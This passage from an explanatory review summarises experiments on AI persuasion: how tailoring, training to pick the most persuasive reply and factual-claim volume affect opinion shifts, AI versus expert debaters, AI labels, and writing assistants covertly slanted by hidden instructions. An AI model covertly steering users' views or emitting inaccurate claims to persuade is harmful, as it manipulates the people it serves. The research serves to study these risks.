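The experiment may also have underestimated GPT-4's persuasiveness. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. Later experiments suggest that keeping its replies this short deprived it of its main advantage.

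### Which features make a chatbot persuasive

Detecting a small effect of tailoring takes many more people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions and whether it had the participant's personal data, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

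| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---:|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Training open-source models to choose persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |

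Tailoring had a real but small effect. A conversation that would shift opinion by 9 points without personal data would shift it by about 9.4 points with it. No method of tailoring added more than one point, even when the model had the person's initial opinion, their written reasons for it and nine facts about their background and politics. This is evidence against the old fear that sorting voters into types gives a campaign great power over them. But a chatbot without personal data can still respond to what people tell it, and this kind of tailoring may be part of the reason conversation persuades more than a fixed message.

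Experiments on other kinds of message have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a campaign with inaccurate data about its audience might do better to send generic messages.

Training had a larger effect than tailoring. In the most successful method, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the program sent that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of the older GPT-4o. Somebody without access to a leading company's best model could therefore build an effective persuasive model.

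The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to use *moral reframing*, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, or *deep canvassing*, which draws out the listener's own experiences, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Political campaigners have used both methods with some success. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

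Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to emphasise information. Its false claims do not seem to be why it persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a side effect of producing so many claims.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

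GPT-4's human opponents in the 2025 debates were ordinary participants with no particular skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with more skilled people. They held an online tournament to find persuasive members of the public, and recruited canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The next table shows how far each group shifted opinion on average, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI shifted it.

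| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 54% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

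The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

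This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the limit changed the length, speed and content of messages at once. The researchers also could not tell why claims persuade. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

In the first two cases, people are responding to arguments rather than deferring to a machine. In the third, they are using a shortcut, much as some people in Dijkstra's experiment accepted an expert system's advice without studying it. But the shortcut here would be to trust the number of arguments, not the computer that made them. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and so did nothing to invoke a computer's authority.

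People were also bad at spotting false claims. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Because the audience is unlikely to notice misinformation, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule against it depends on the people who build and run the program.

Joseph Weizenbaum suggested in 1966 that the illusion of understanding might make a program's judgment seem credible. These experiments give that idea little support, at least for politics. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Changing its emotional language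 or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change their donations.

A chatbot can raise money, however. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, though typing to strangers may not have suited the canvassers.

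### Telling people that a message comes from AI

An AI label should make a message more persuasive if people defer to computers, and less persuasive if they distrust them. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, labeled as the work of AI, labeled as the work of human experts, or unlabeled. The messages shifted opinions by about ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Neither deference to computers nor distrust of them seems to have much effect on how persuasive short political messages are.

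By contrast, Salvi and colleagues found that participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had debated a person. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, and some participants may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because the arguments were so good.

The effect of an AI label also matters for ethics, because Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allowed designers to keep their methods secret if disclosure would undermine a good cause. If the label does not weaken a message, a charity can hardly use that exception to justify hiding its chatbot. It might have a better case for hiding a sales chatbot, since an earlier study found that sales fell when a chatbot disclosed that it was one.

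A warning about bias can reduce persuasion more than a label can. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. They may have discounted its arguments as they would a partisan's.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

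People in a debate know that their opponent is arguing against them, but a program that suggests how to finish a sentence does not look like an opponent. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to suggest how to continue their text whenever they paused.

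To slant the assistant's suggestions, the program added an instruction, which the participant never saw, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. The researchers found that GPT-3 tended to follow the opinion of a person who argued strongly for the other side, so they repeated the instruction just before the last sentence the person had written.

People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's position in a given sentence. Accepting suggestions to finish sooner doesn't seem to fully explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any, and the slant also affected people who spent several minutes on their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

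Few people noticed the slant, especially when the assistant reinforced what they already thought. Only 10% of the people it agreed with denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. However, the researchers had to infer people's earlier views from a question asked at the end, so they could not measure how much any individual's views had changed.

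A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in March 2026, did measure this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those with a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The assistant also had more influence than a list of the same arguments that people read before writing, so new information alone cannot explain the effect.

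In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not. Most people again thought the assistant was balanced. Warning some people about its bias before they started and telling others immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift.

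Warnings had worked better against a biased ChatGPT and against biased search results, where they roughly halved the effect. One possible reason is that people can discount somebody else's argument more easily than one they have just put into their own words. But in the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. The researchers do not know how the influence works. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind. A warning beside each suggestion might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

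This is close to what Moor feared. Users see what they type and what the program suggests, but not the instruction that shapes those suggestions, and checking for factual errors would not reveal the slant. Jakesch and colleagues call the effect *latent persuasion* and point out that a model can have a slant by accident. An accidental slant falls outside Fogg's definition, which requires someone to intend the influence. Removing every slant may be impossible. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest, much as Moor's honest programmer had to choose an order for the flights.

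The influence may also reach readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers who did not know which texts involved AI thought writers were more opinionated when the writers had used AI. When writers learned of these distortions, they objected to many of them but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Other readers found AI-assisted texts more persuasive when the AI had distorted them more. A writer may therefore approve a text that expresses a stronger opinion than they hold, and then persuade others with it.

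### Outside the experiments

All these experiments used volunteers, and nearly all recruited people who took surveys for pay. In the 2026 study, political conversations with the AI and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long discussing a policy with a campaign's chatbot without pay, and those who did might already be interested or sympathetic. The slanted assistants were also probably more one-sided than most commercial products, and people used them only once.

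Chatbots seem to have less effect when people already know a lot about the choice. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canadian and Polish elections. American voters had been hearing about the candidates for months or years, so a chatbot could give them less new information.

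The effects also fade. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up in September 2026 covered 2,782 participants from the comparison with debaters and canvassers, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

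A shift of two points after several months is small, but it came from short conversations, and politeness to the researchers is unlikely to explain a change that lasted that long. People who use a chatbot or writing assistant every day could receive the same slant hundreds of times. The effect might build up, or people might get used to the slant and stop responding, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show which happens.
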